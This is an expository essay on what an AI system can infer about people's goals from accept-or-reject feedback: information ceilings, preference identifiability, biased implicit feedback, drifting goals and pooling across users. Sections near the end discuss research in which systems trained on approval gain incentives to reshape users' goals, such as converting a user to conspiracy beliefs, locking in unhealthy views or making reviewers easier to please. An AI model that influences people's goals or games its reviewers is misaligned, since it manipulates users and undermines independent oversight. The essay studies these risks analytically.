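Neuroscientists disagree about whether real brains have such a ceiling, even though they have far more data than any one planner could provide. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* used simultaneous recordings of hundreds of cells in the visual cortex of awake mice. The theory predicts how information should grow with the number of cells if a ceiling exists, and the recordings showed signs of that pattern.

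Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached the opposite conclusion using larger recordings, with roughly 18,000 to 21,000 cells in each of five mice. The mice watched striped patterns tilted between 43 and 47 degrees, and the researchers tested how well the cells distinguished smaller tilts from larger ones. The largest components of the shared noise grew in proportion to the number of cells, as a ceiling would require, but they did not line up closely enough with the signal to stop information from growing. In one mouse, Fisher information grew roughly as the square root of the number of cells, and the researchers inferred unlimited growth in all five.

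Both studies extrapolate to larger groups of cells from how information grows in the groups they sampled, so the question remains open. The 2026 result also shows that shared errors can slow the growth of information without stopping it. If the Fisher information in a planner's responses grew as the square root of their number, going from 100 to 10,000 responses would add about 1.7 bits about a single number, instead of the 3.3 bits that linear growth would add. A company that wants a ceiling to protect its reviewers would find it very hard to confirm one from a response log.

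### How a system can get past the ceiling

A shared error does no harm if it cancels out. Suppose that the system wants to know how much more readily the planner accepts rail plans than bus plans, and that the planner reviews m of each. A harsh planner rejects more of both, but the difference between the two acceptance rates stays about the same. If all the errors have correlation r, the variance of this difference is

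2σ²(1 − r)/m,

which keeps falling as m grows. With r = 0.05, it is 5% lower than it would be if the same amount of error were independent. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke describe the same effect in groups of cells with different sensitivities, where uniform correlations can slightly improve the coding. A planner's general harshness can therefore limit what a system learns about their overall standard without limiting what it learns about their trade-offs. An interface that flatters only rail lines is more harmful, because its effect doesn't cancel.

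Stronger correlations can help more. Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, tested this by recording cells in a rat retina while showing it a flickering checkerboard, drifting stripes and moving disks. They compared how much information each pair of nearby cells carried before and after shuffling the recordings across repetitions to remove the shared noise. Shared noise generally reduced the information about the checkerboard. With the stripes, it helped some pairs and hurt others. With the disks, it helped, even though noise and signal pushed the cells' activity in the same direction, a combination that neuroscientists had expected to be harmful.

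Noise shared by two cells makes their combined activity less reliable but the difference between them more reliable. The gain outweighs the loss only when the noise correlation is strong enough relative to the signal correlation. Mahuas and colleagues found in a simulation of two cells that even information-limiting noise could raise mutual information if it was strong enough, although it always lowered Fisher information. The two measures can change in opposite directions because Fisher information concerns only small differences between nearby stimuli, while mutual information covers the whole range.

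These comparisons keep the total noise in each cell fixed, so more shared noise means less private noise. Mahuas and colleagues found one exception, when the stimulus affects both cells in exactly the same way. The formula for the effective number of responses describes that case, because every response depends on θ in the same way. Their result therefore doesn't help a system that shows the planner only one kind of plan, but it suggests that one that shows a varied set of plans can learn more than the formula implies.

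A system can also estimate the shared error and subtract it. If glossy presentation makes the planner more lenient and every plan is glossy, the system can't distinguish the leniency from a higher θ. If a random half of the plans are plain, the difference in acceptance rates between glossy and plain plans shows how much the gloss raises acceptance. Subtracting this effect removes the ceiling due to the gloss, as long as the planner's response to a plain plan reflects their goals.

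A separate measurement of the shared error raises the ceiling without necessarily removing it. Suppose that a test on plans with known costs shows how far the planner misreads costs, and that this test has an error variance of 0.05. The variance of the remaining shared error is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.04.

The lowest achievable error falls from about 0.45 million to 0.2 million, and the ceiling rises from 20 responses to 100. Someone who wants to keep the ceiling must therefore prevent the system from measuring the shared error. This matters for privacy methods that deliberately repeat the same random noise.

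### When goals and bias cannot be told apart

Some shared errors never vary and affect every plan alike. If b is such an error, the planner's responses depend only on the sum θ + b. A planner with θ = 3 and no error responds exactly like one with θ = 2.5 and an error of 0.5, so θ is not identifiable from the responses alone.

The system can narrow θ down only if it has information about b from another source. The figure of 0.45 million applies to a system that has information about the usual size of such errors. For that system, 10,000 responses provide about 2.4 bits of information about θ and about 6.9 bits about θ + b. The system needs only this sum to predict which plans the planner will accept, so it can learn to win approval very reliably while having little information about what the planner wants.

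Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem extends well beyond constant errors. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a decision procedure, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. They then suppose that an observer can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

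The observer still cannot work out the reward function, because for any reward function, some decision procedure produces the observed behaviour. One such procedure ignores the reward function and outputs the behaviour directly. If a system acts on a reward function that merely fits the behaviour, the loss could be at least half the worst possible loss.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they find several absurd explanations that are nearly as short as possible. The person might want nothing and just behave this way, might want only to do whatever they do and do it perfectly, or might want to avoid whatever they do and fail every time. Each of these takes only a few more lines of code than a description of the behaviour itself.

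Preferring simpler explanations also does not help to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite. Suppose the planner wants fast, cheap networks and chooses fairly well. Someone who wants slow, expensive networks and chooses badly to the same degree would make the same choices. A program can turn one explanation into the other by reversing two signs, so their lengths are almost the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann go on to conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the strength of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

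The conjecture is open to two objections. First, a reasonable explanation can be complex without a simpler one existing. If people's behaviour comes from goals and biases, the shortest program that reproduces it may have to contain both, and the absurd explanations would then be slightly longer. Second, the argument seems to count equally against preferring simple theories in science. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, yet scientists still get good results from that preference.

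These objections weaken the conjecture, but neither removes the problem of reversed signs. The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because two theories that predict the same events are equally useful for prediction, whereas two explanations with opposite goals would lead a helpful system to do opposite things. The system therefore needs at least one assumption that it cannot get from behaviour, though it might be quite weak, such as that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share some assumptions of this kind.

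The logistic model in the cost example assumes that the planner is most uncertain about a plan when its cost equals θ, so that mistakes in either direction are equally likely there. If the planner misreads every cost, more responses will make the system more confident in the wrong value of θ.

### Evidence that acceptance is biased

People who use AI writing tools accept suggested text for many reasons besides wanting to say it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people in the US and UK to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set to argue for one side, suggested text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Immediately afterwards, each person watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking.

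Most participants said they accepted suggestions because they broadly agreed with them. But some accepted text just because it didn't contradict what they planned to say. Others treated the suggestions as a default, admired the prose, or found it easier to judge a sentence than to write one. One person had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disagreed with the assistant but accepted a few suggestions to see how it worked, while planning how to delete them. Rejections were ambiguous too. One participant rejected a suggestion they considered fine because they preferred their own words.

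Nineteen interviews cannot show how common each reason is, and the researchers deliberately biased the assistant. Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 people in an earlier experiment, about two-thirds of whom had used an assistant that took sides. People who saw suggestions about a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people accepted directly. A system that used the finished essay instead of the clicks would therefore still be measuring some of its own influence.

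This kind of acceptance can lose most of the information about what a writer wants to say. Suppose a writer wants to say 30% of the suggested sentences, has no objection to another 50%, and objects to the remaining 20%. If the writer accepts only the sentences they want to say, each response carries 0.88 bits about whether they wanted the sentence. If they accept every sentence they don't object to, each response carries only 0.12 bits about whether they wanted it, but 0.72 bits about whether they object to it. The system therefore quickly learns which sentences the writer will tolerate.

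Feedback is even more ambiguous in the many products that record clicks and copies instead of asking users for a verdict. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that such data contain no definite disapproval. A user copies an answer only if they like it and have a reason to copy it, so a missing copy might mean that the answer was bad, or that the user read it, was satisfied and moved on.

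The reasons for copying also differ between tasks. Wang and colleagues give the example of factual answers, which people often copy into documents, and casual conversation, which they rarely copy even when they enjoy it. Suppose that users like 70% of both factual and conversational answers, but copy 60% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the conversational ones. The copy rates are then 42% and 3.5%. If every missing copy were treated as disapproval, users would appear to like factual answers 12 times as often, even though they liked nearly half of the uncopied factual answers and more than two-thirds of the uncopied conversational ones.

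Wang and colleagues propose estimating, for each answer, the chance that the user likes it and the chance that the user gives feedback if they do. They prove that training with this method is unbiased if the system correctly estimates the chance that the user liked each uncopied answer. But the data determine only the product of the two probabilities. A 70% chance of liking and a 5% chance of copying give the same copy rate as a 5% chance of liking and a 70% chance of copying. The system needs a further assumption to distinguish these cases, as it does with Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed signs.

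Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets of explicit ratings. They hid some of the ratings according to rules they had chosen, so they could check the results against the originals, and they report that the method recovered preferences accurately. Real users may have reasons for giving feedback that do not follow such rules, so the tests do not settle whether the method would work with them.

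### What asking twice can reveal

A system can measure part of a person's inconsistency by asking the same question twice. Suppose that the planner has an independent chance p of accepting a plan each time they see it. The two answers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If the answers agree 82% of the time, the planner gives their less usual answer 10% of the time. This *test-retest noise* is the part of the error that changes between occasions, and the system can reduce it by asking more often. The 10% estimate is too low if the planner remembers the first answer and repeats it.

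A retest cannot detect an error that the planner makes both times. If the planner overlooks maintenance costs in every plan, the answers may agree perfectly and still be wrong about what the planner wants.

Varying the time between the two questions helps separate errors caused by the planner's mood from those caused by longer-lasting habits, because answers given on the same afternoon share both, while answers a month apart share only the habits. If agreement is 90% on the same day and 80% a month later, a passing mood might explain the difference.

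The way the system asks can also affect the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 survey study in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. A system can randomise the order and estimate that effect, as it can with glossy plans. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1974 study in which some people changed their view of what was rational after the researchers argued for one of the answers. It would be a mistake to treat those changes as noise, because a person who hears a good argument may have better reasons for the second answer. Similarly, waiting a month between two questions gives the planner's mood time to pass, but their goals may also change in that time.

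## Goals that change over time

A planner who moves to the suburbs may start to care about a bus route they used to ignore, and one whose city is short of money may reject plans they would have accepted last year. *Drift* is any change in the goal parameter θ over time. It makes old responses less useful for predicting new ones, but it gives a system more to learn, because the planner has a series of goals instead of one.

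### Current goals and past goals

When goals drift, cumulative information can mean two quantities. *Information about current goals* is what all responses so far provide about the current value of θ. *Information about the history of goals* is what they provide about θ's whole path so far. The second is at least as large as the first because the path includes the current value.

Suppose that each January the planner picks one of two priorities at random and keeps it for the year, and that a year of responses is enough to identify it. After 10 years, the responses carry 10 bits of information about the history of the planner's goals, and after 20 years they carry 20 bits, but in both cases only 1 bit is about the current priority. When the planner picks again the next January, the system has no information about the new priority until a new response arrives.

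For Kumar and Garrabrant's audit problem, information about current goals matters most, because reviewers approve plans that suit what they want now. Someone who dislikes having a permanent record of their past wishes has more reason to worry about information about their earlier goals.

### A goal that wanders

In the cost example, θ was the amount, in millions a year, that the planner would spend to cut the average journey by one minute. Suppose θ now follows a random walk, moving up or down between responses by a random amount with variance q. If q = 0.0001, a typical step is only 10,000 a year, but the typical total change is about 100,000 after 100 responses and 1 million after 10,000.

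Let P be the variance of the system's error just after a response. By the time of the next response θ has moved, so the variance has grown to P + q. The response then adds its Fisher information J. If the error is roughly bell-shaped, precision (one divided by the variance) simply adds up:

1 / P(new) = 1 / (P + q) + J.

Early on, P is large and each response reduces it a good deal. As P shrinks, the reductions get smaller, until each response only makes up for the drift since the last one. From then on the new P equals the old one, so

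1/P − 1/(P + q) = J.

Multiplying both sides by P(P + q) and dividing by J gives

P² + qP = q/J.

When q is much smaller than P, the term qP hardly matters, and P is about √(q/J). With q = 0.0001 and J = 0.25, P is about 0.02, so the typical error is about 0.14 million. For a fixed goal, the error variance after n responses is 1/(nJ), so the system would reach the same precision after about 200 responses. With drift, further responses at the same pace never improve on that precision.

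The information about the history keeps growing. Each response reduces the variance from P + q to P, which is worth

½ log₂((P + q)/P) ≈ 0.0036 bits.

That comes to 36 bits over 10,000 responses and 3,600 bits over a million. For a fixed θ, going from 10,000 to a million responses adds only 3.3 bits. Responses therefore give more information in total when the goal drifts, but nearly all of the extra information is about past values of θ.

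The information about the current θ also increases, though slowly, because θ could have drifted anywhere in an ever wider range and the system still locates it to within 0.14 million. If θ was equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 10 million, this widening adds about 0.3 bits over the first 10,000 responses and about 2.1 bits over the first million.

The system has to discount old responses to reach the error of 0.14 million. The best estimate gives a response half the weight of the newest one once about 140 more have arrived. A system that assumes θ is fixed and weights all responses equally becomes less accurate as responses accumulate. After 10,000 responses its typical error is about 0.58 million, because it is estimating the planner's average goal over the whole period.

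Making each response less informative has a surprisingly small effect on how well a system can track a drifting goal. If J falls a hundredfold, to 0.0025, the system needs a hundred times as many responses to learn a fixed goal to the same precision. If the goal drifts, more responses cannot restore the earlier precision, but P rises only about tenfold, to 0.2. The typical error rises from 0.14 million to 0.45 million, and the system has about 1.7 fewer bits of information about the current θ. Each response also adds about a tenth as much information about the goal's history, though the total still grows without limit.

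The pace of responses also matters, because goals presumably drift with time and events rather than with the number of plans reviewed. If the planner reviews a hundred times as many plans in the same period, q falls a hundredfold, P falls tenfold, and the typical error drops to about 0.045 million. A company can therefore follow its users' goals more closely by asking more often, but not by waiting longer.

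### Tracking a goal at a limited rate

The random walk is one case of a more general problem in information theory. A sender watches a moving quantity and may send only a limited number of bits at each step, and a receiver has to estimate the quantity immediately from the messages so far. Lev and Khina (2020), in *Gauss–Markov Source Tracking with Side Information*, set out the standard result for a quantity whose next value is a times its present value plus a random change of variance q. If D is the average squared error, the sender needs at least

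R = ½ log₂((a²D + q)/D)

bits per step. Solving for D gives the smallest error possible at a given rate:

D ≥ q / (2^(2R) − a²).

The reasoning resembles the derivation of P. Between messages, the receiver's error variance grows from D to a²D + q. A message of R bits can divide this variance by at most 2^(2R), and in the steady state it must return to D. With a = 1 and D = 0.02, the formula gives 0.0036 bits per response, the same as for the random walk. Lev and Khina note that senders generally cannot reach this bound and that it may be loose at low rates, so the actual error could be well above it.

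If a is between −1 and 1, the goal keeps returning to an average. For example, a planner might usually be willing to spend about 3 million, with a typical deviation of 0.5 million, and 99% of any deviation might carry over to the next response. A system with information only about the average is off by about 0.5 million. If it also uses the planner's responses, with J = 0.25, its typical error levels off at about 0.33 million, and it never has more than about 0.62 bits of information about where θ is within its usual range. *Tracking an Auto-Regressive Process with Limited Communication per Unit Time* (Jinan, Parag and Tyagi, 2020) shows that, between updates, the best estimate's deviation from the average shrinks by a factor of a at each step. In the example, 37% of an estimated deviation is left after 100 steps without an update.

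Jinan and colleagues also asked whether the sender should send rough updates at every opportunity or more precise ones less often. Frequent rough updates are best if the coding is ideal and the quantity has very many dimensions. Most practical codes leave a fixed error in each update, so rarer, more precise updates can work better. By analogy, an occasional careful questionnaire might be a better way to track a planner's goals than daily verdicts, if every quick verdict contains an error that more verdicts do not reduce.

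Even as θ moves, its average, the size of its steps and the strength of the pull back toward the average may stay fixed. A system can learn these three numbers in the usual way. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, extended the (d/2) log n law to dependent data whose statistics change over time. They proved that, under mild conditions, the total prediction loss added by not knowing d fixed parameters grows no faster than (d/2) log n. Averaged over the possible parameters, this added loss equals the information the data carry about them. For three numbers, going from 100 to 10,000 responses therefore adds at most about 10 bits. A system can thus keep learning slowly about what a person is usually like after its information about their present state has levelled off.

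If a = 1, the goal wanders, and with no messages the error grows without bound. Any information rate above zero can keep the error finite. With q = 0.0001 and a limit of 0.001 bits per interaction, the typical error could not fall below 0.27, but a thousand bits about the goal's history could still accumulate over a million interactions.

Efficient ways of tracking a wandering quantity can be fragile. In *Source coding and channel requirements for unstable processes*, Sahai and Mitter quote the information theorist Toby Berger, who had proved the first coding theorem for this case, warning that the receiver would eventually lose track completely if even very rare transmission errors went uncorrected. When each message reports only the latest change, any mistake stays in the running total permanently. A planner's verdicts are much less efficient but less vulnerable to errors, because each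 depends on θ itself, and a misleading one loses its influence as newer ones arrive.

If a is greater than 1 or less than −1, the goal diverges. Two planners who start out almost alike move further apart at every step, as might happen if each small commitment to rail made a planner keener on the next. The system needs log₂|a| bits per step to keep its error from growing. With a = 1.01, this is 0.0144 bits, so a system limited to 0.01 bits per interaction would lose track of the goal altogether.

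Sahai and Mitter proved that the information in a diverging process consists of two streams. The first, at log₂|a| bits per step, contains what the receiver needs from the past to follow the future. The second contains details of the path that are irrelevant to the future. To hold the error variance at 0.02 with a = 1.01 and q = 0.0001, the sender needs at least 0.0179 bits per step, about four-fifths of which is in the first stream. When a = 1, log₂|a| is zero and all the information is in the second stream. This fits the finding that the history of a wandering goal keeps getting longer while the precision about its current value stays constant.

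The first stream also has to be very reliable. Any mistake in it is multiplied by a at every step, so the chance that it is still uncorrected has to fall faster than the damage grows. A channel's ordinary capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry bits with few errors, does not guarantee this. Engineers use a stricter measure called anytime capacity, which is never higher than ordinary capacity. Bacinoglu, Sun and Uysal (2020), in *On the Trackability of Stochastic Processes*, derived upper bounds on anytime capacity and conditions for keeping the tracking error finite, but nobody has found a general formula for this capacity. A system could therefore lose track of a planner whose goals diverged, even if the average response carried enough bits. In practice, people's goals cannot diverge for long, because budgets and habits limit how extreme they get.

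People's accept-or-reject responses track θ much less accurately than the bound allows. At 1 bit per response, with a = 1 and q = 0.0001, the smallest possible error variance is about 0.00003, a typical error of 6,000. The system in the random-walk example had a typical error of 140,000. The bound assumes a sender who knows θ exactly, knows the receiver's current estimate, has agreed a code with the receiver, and spends every bit on the difference. The planner only judges the current plan, and wavers when its cost is close to θ. A single verdict locates θ only to within about 2 million, while θ typically moves 10,000 between verdicts, so nearly all of the uncertainty in the verdict comes from the planner's wavering. Planners could help the system keep up far better by writing that they would now pay half a million more.

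### How much people's goals drift

The first large-scale evidence on drift came from film ratings. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) analysed more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Each customer's test ratings came later than the ratings used for fitting, so a model could predict them well only if what it had learned still applied.

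Koren began with simple models that predict a rating from the customer's generosity and the film's popularity. With both held constant, the typical error was 0.9799 stars. It fell to 0.9771 when each film's popularity could change, and to 0.9731 when each customer's generosity could also drift steadily. Adding a separate adjustment for every customer on every day reduced it to 0.9605. About two-thirds of the total improvement came from effects that lasted a single day. Koren suggests that these reflect moods, the influence of one rating on the next, or different people sharing an account. They are more like temporary errors shared by a day's ratings than changes in what anyone wants.

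He then let each customer's tastes change as well, so that a fan of psychological thrillers could become a fan of crime dramas. In a model that describes each film and customer with 200 numbers, including all the time effects cut the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799. With time effects, a model using only 20 numbers did slightly better than the 200-number model without them. These results do not separate changes in taste from changes in how generously customers rate, so they cannot show how much tastes changed.

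One of Koren's results seems to conflict with the random-walk calculation. He tried discounting older ratings at many different rates, and predictions were best with no discount. Koren's explanation is that many old preferences persist, and that old ratings also show which films go together. If someone liked two films in the same week five years ago, the films are probably related, whatever that person likes now. The average customer had only about 200 ratings, so discarding information made predictions worse. Discounting helps when goals change and recent responses are plentiful, but the history is worth keeping when goals are mostly stable or when old responses show something other than the person's current goals.

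*Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's goals can shift a great deal over months of use, but most metrics and modelling techniques for language models do not allow for changing preferences. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in *HorizonBench*. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys in which they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as food, daily routines and attitudes to risk, on a seven-point scale. Each time, they also named something new they intended to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again two weeks later.

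Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events with complete ratings, 17.5% met this criterion, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Those ratings moved by 3.64 points on average, though the three-point threshold guarantees a large average. Some of the movement may be test-retest noise, and two ratings are too few to separate it from real change. Participants also chose preferences they expected the event to affect, so these figures do not apply to preferences in general.

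These results suggest that goals may often jump after particular events instead of wandering in small steps, which affects what a system can learn. Suppose the planner's θ jumps by 1 million about once in 10,000 responses and otherwise stays fixed. The average variance per response is still 0.0001, but a system that notices the jumps can eventually reduce its error to a few tens of thousands between them. After a jump, it will be badly wrong until it has seen a few dozen new responses, unless it has some other sign that the planner's life has changed.

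Current language models are not very good at using such signs. Li and colleagues simulated six months of conversations for each of 360 users, using their human data to set how often preferences changed. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. A model must then pick which of five replies suits the user best. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies suits the old preference.

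The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. All 25 picked the outdated option more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly, and all did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects were small on average, with the outdated option accounting for 29.2% of errors instead of 25%, and accuracy 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences. Changing preferences explain only part of the difficulty, because the models also did poorly on preferences that had not changed. This was partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history.

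In a separate test on 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon received only the relevant conversations and scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. Searching the history for relevant passages did not help other models either, because a conversation about a new job does not mention the preference it changed. The models failed to use information that was in the conversations, since human annotators who saw the old preference and the conversation about the event could usually infer the new preference, with a majority choosing the intended answer on 87% of 60 questions.

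Some methods rely on part of a user's goals staying stable. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) record how a model's internal activity changes when a user asks for a revision, average these changes over the user's sessions, and add the average to the model's activity when it answers new questions. They acknowledge that a user's goals may change but expect a stable component to survive the averaging. An AI judge with access to the users' profiles preferred the adjusted answers. But the 40 users were simulated with fixed profiles, so the test could not show what happens when the stable component changes. If it did change, an equal-weight average would lag behind, as in the random-walk example.

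Accept-or-reject responses also make it hard to tell whether a person's goals have changed. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of assistants over long periods, simulated users add, modify and drop preferences, and an explicit rejection is one sign of a dropped preference. But if a planner rejects a rail plan after accepting ten similar ones, a system cannot tell from that response alone whether the planner has changed their mind or is having a bad day. Until it has more responses, it risks reacting to noise or missing a real change.

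### When the system changes the goals

An AI system's own outputs can change θ, although the theory of drift assumes that the changes have other causes. Planners who see hundreds of well-argued plans for rail lines may come to want rail lines. Bhat and colleagues found that an assistant's suggestions influenced what people wrote about, though not necessarily what they wanted.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of goals that change over time. In this model, θ includes anything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the system can change both the situation and θ, so the person may later judge the same action differently.

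In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob does not want this now and would not want it even if he were going to become a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see more. Bob scores the first conspiracy theory −100, because he still judges it by his original standards, but he scores each later one +100. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time, its best strategy over more than two steps is to convert him.

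Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. A system trained to maximise a planner's acceptances over many months would have it too. The system could raise its score by improving its plans or by making the planner easier to please.

Judging everything by the person's initial goals avoids some of these problems but creates others. If Bob starts out sceptical of conspiracy theories, the system leaves him alone. If he starts out believing them, it keeps showing them to him so that he remains a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user approves of at the outset, when he endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then encourages these, even if he would later have questioned them.

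The choice of weights in a tracking method implicitly favors either a person's earlier goals or their later ones. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later orders a burger. A system that discounts old responses will treat the burger as what she wants, while one that gives more weight to her first request will refuse. More responses would make the system more certain of what Alice wanted at each moment, but would not settle which moment's wishes it should follow.

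Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for when goals can change, and found that each either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that in many settings the system should do nothing. Shorter planning horizons remove some incentives to influence people and create others. These results concern perfect optimisers in small examples, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict in Bob's case depends on the scores they chose. The results show that ordinary training on approval can create an incentive to influence users without anyone intending it, but not how strongly a real system would influence them. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort in how often people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose goals should count.

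Influence also makes mutual information a less reliable measure of what a system can do. Suppose half of a group of planners favour rail and half favour buses, so that finding out one planner's preference takes 1 bit. If the system's plans gradually persuade people until 97% favour rail, the uncertainty about any one planner falls to 0.19 bits. The system can then guess rail for every planner and be right 97% of the time without using any responses. It has almost no information about individual planners, but it can predict their preferences because it has made them alike. A limit on the information that flows from people to the system does not prevent this, because the influence flows from the system to people.

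In the random-walk model, a push of known size would not affect the system's precision, because the system could add it to its estimate. Finding out how large the push was is harder. If planners accept more rail plans this year than last, the plans may have improved, the planners' goals may have drifted on their own, or the system may have changed them. The system cannot distinguish these explanations using the responses alone, much as it could not separate θ from a constant bias.

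A system can also misread people in a way that looks like a change of goals. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a scenario in which a user tells an assistant about frustrations at work and then refuses to write a report. The assistant has inferred that the user cares deeply about keeping the job, so it takes the refusals and the continued conversation as evidence that the user would prefer to finish the report first and rest afterwards. The scenario illustrates a theoretical framework and is not evidence of how often this happens. If this did happen, the system's estimate would move away from the user's goals, and the log would seem to support the estimate because the system would be reading each rejection as a kind of agreement.

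Influence damages the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted at least as much as information does, because reviewers whose standards have moved towards the system's plans will approve those plans sincerely. Developers could check for this by asking planners who have never used the system to review some of the plans. If these newcomers are much less impressed than the regular reviewers, the regular reviewers' goals have probably moved, assuming the two groups wanted similar things to begin with.

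## Pooling responses from many users

*Pooling* means using the responses of many people to fit one model. A planner who reviews three plans a week would take more than 6,000 years to give a system a million responses, but a million planners could do it in a day. People's goals also overlap, so pooled responses give the system information about planners who have never used it.

### One response from each of a million people

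Statisticians often split each person's goal parameter into two parts:

θᵢ = μ + δᵢ.

The *shared component*, μ, is common to the population, and the *individual component*, δᵢ, is person i's deviation from it. In the cost example, μ is the average planner's θ, in millions a year. Suppose the individual components have a variance of 1, so a typical planner's θ is about a million above or below the average. A million planners each give one response, with a Fisher information of 0.25 per response.

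Such a response is roughly equivalent to a measurement of that planner's θ with an error variance of 1/0.25 = 4. As a measurement of μ it is worse, because the planner is not average, and the variance rises to 4 + 1 = 5. These errors are independent from one planner to the next, so the average over a million planners has a variance of

5 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005.

The system can therefore estimate the shared component to within about 2,200 a year. It still has very little information about any one planner. Precision adds up as before, so a planner's remaining variance is

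1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

The typical error about that planner falls only from 1 million to about 0.89 million, which is worth 0.16 bits.

For learning about the population, the number of people matters more than the number of responses. If one planner gave all million responses, the shared component would still have a variance of about 1, because that planner's own deviation, like the shared errors described earlier, never averages out. Two responses from the same planner have a correlation of 1/5 as measurements of μ, so no number of them can carry more information about μ than five responses from different people. A thousand planners with a thousand responses each would give a variance of about 0.001, which is about 200 times the variance from a million planners who respond once each.

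Limiting the number of responses per person therefore does not limit what a system can learn about people in general. This matters for the audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want to protect. If most planners overlook maintenance costs, that habit is part of the shared component, and a system could learn it by asking each person only one question.

Learning the shared component also gives the system information about people who have never responded, and they cannot prevent this by refusing to use the system. Suppose that, with no data, the system would give any planner's θ a variance of 9. After it pools a million responses, the variance for a planner it has never encountered is about 1. This reduction amounts to about 1.6 bits of information, roughly what the system would get from four of that planner's own responses.

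One response per person doesn't show whether people differ from one another or each person's answers vary. If 60% of planners accept a certain plan, each of them might have a 60% chance of accepting it, or 60% might always accept it and the rest never. The calculation above avoided this problem by assuming that the system already had the individual variance. If each planner responded to two plans of the same kind, their two answers would agree 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second.

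Pairs of responses from the same person also reveal which tastes go together, such as whether planners who like trams dislike car parks. If there are 100 kinds of plan and each of a million planners judges two of them, about 200 planners will have judged any given pair. A cap of two responses per person restricts the system much less than a cap of one, because it lets the system learn how people differ as well as what they have in common.

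### Common dimensions of taste

Pooling makes individuals cheaper to model when their tastes vary along a few common dimensions. Imagine a table with a row for each planner and a column for each plan, where every entry is how strongly that planner favours that plan. In a *low-rank* model, r numbers describe each planner and r numbers describe each plan, and an entry is the sum of their products:

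Mᵢⱼ = wᵢ₁R₁ⱼ + … + wᵢᵣRᵣⱼ.

With a million planners, 10,000 plans and five dimensions, the table has 10 billion entries, but about 5 million numbers determine all of them. Only 50,000 of those numbers describe the plans, and everyone's responses help to estimate them. A new planner adds only five unknown numbers. Koren's models of film ratings had this structure, with up to 200 numbers for each customer and each film.

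The number of responses needed from each person grows with the number of dimensions and hardly at all with the number of plans. *One-Bit Matrix Completion with Differential Privacy* (2021) cites a proof that filling in a table with n rows, n columns and r dimensions takes on the order of nr entries times a power of log n. Per person, that is on the order of r entries times the same slowly growing factor. The result assumes that each observed entry is an exact number.

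Accept-or-reject data contain only a yes or no for each observed entry. Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) proved in *1-Bit Matrix Completion* that a system can still recover the underlying strengths accurately if the table has few dimensions and no strength exceeds a fixed limit. The limit is necessary because a planner who always accepts a plan would give the same responses whether they liked it strongly or very strongly. A system that only predicts the chance of acceptance doesn't need the limit. Wavering helps the system recover the sizes of the strengths. This would be impossible if everyone were perfectly consistent, because doubling every strength in the table would leave all the responses unchanged.

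Davenport and colleagues also tried the method on film ratings from 1 to 5. They reduced each rating to a single bit, and their method still predicted significantly better than standard methods that had the original ratings. This suggests that reducing ratings to accept-or-reject responses loses less information than one might expect. It does not prove that a yes or no is more informative than a rating, because the difference may be partly due to the standard methods treating ratings as points on a continuous scale. *1-Bit Matrix Completion under Exact Low-Rank Constraint* (2015) later fixed the number of dimensions exactly instead of approximately, and proved that the error then shrinks faster as the table grows, provided the share of observed entries stays the same.

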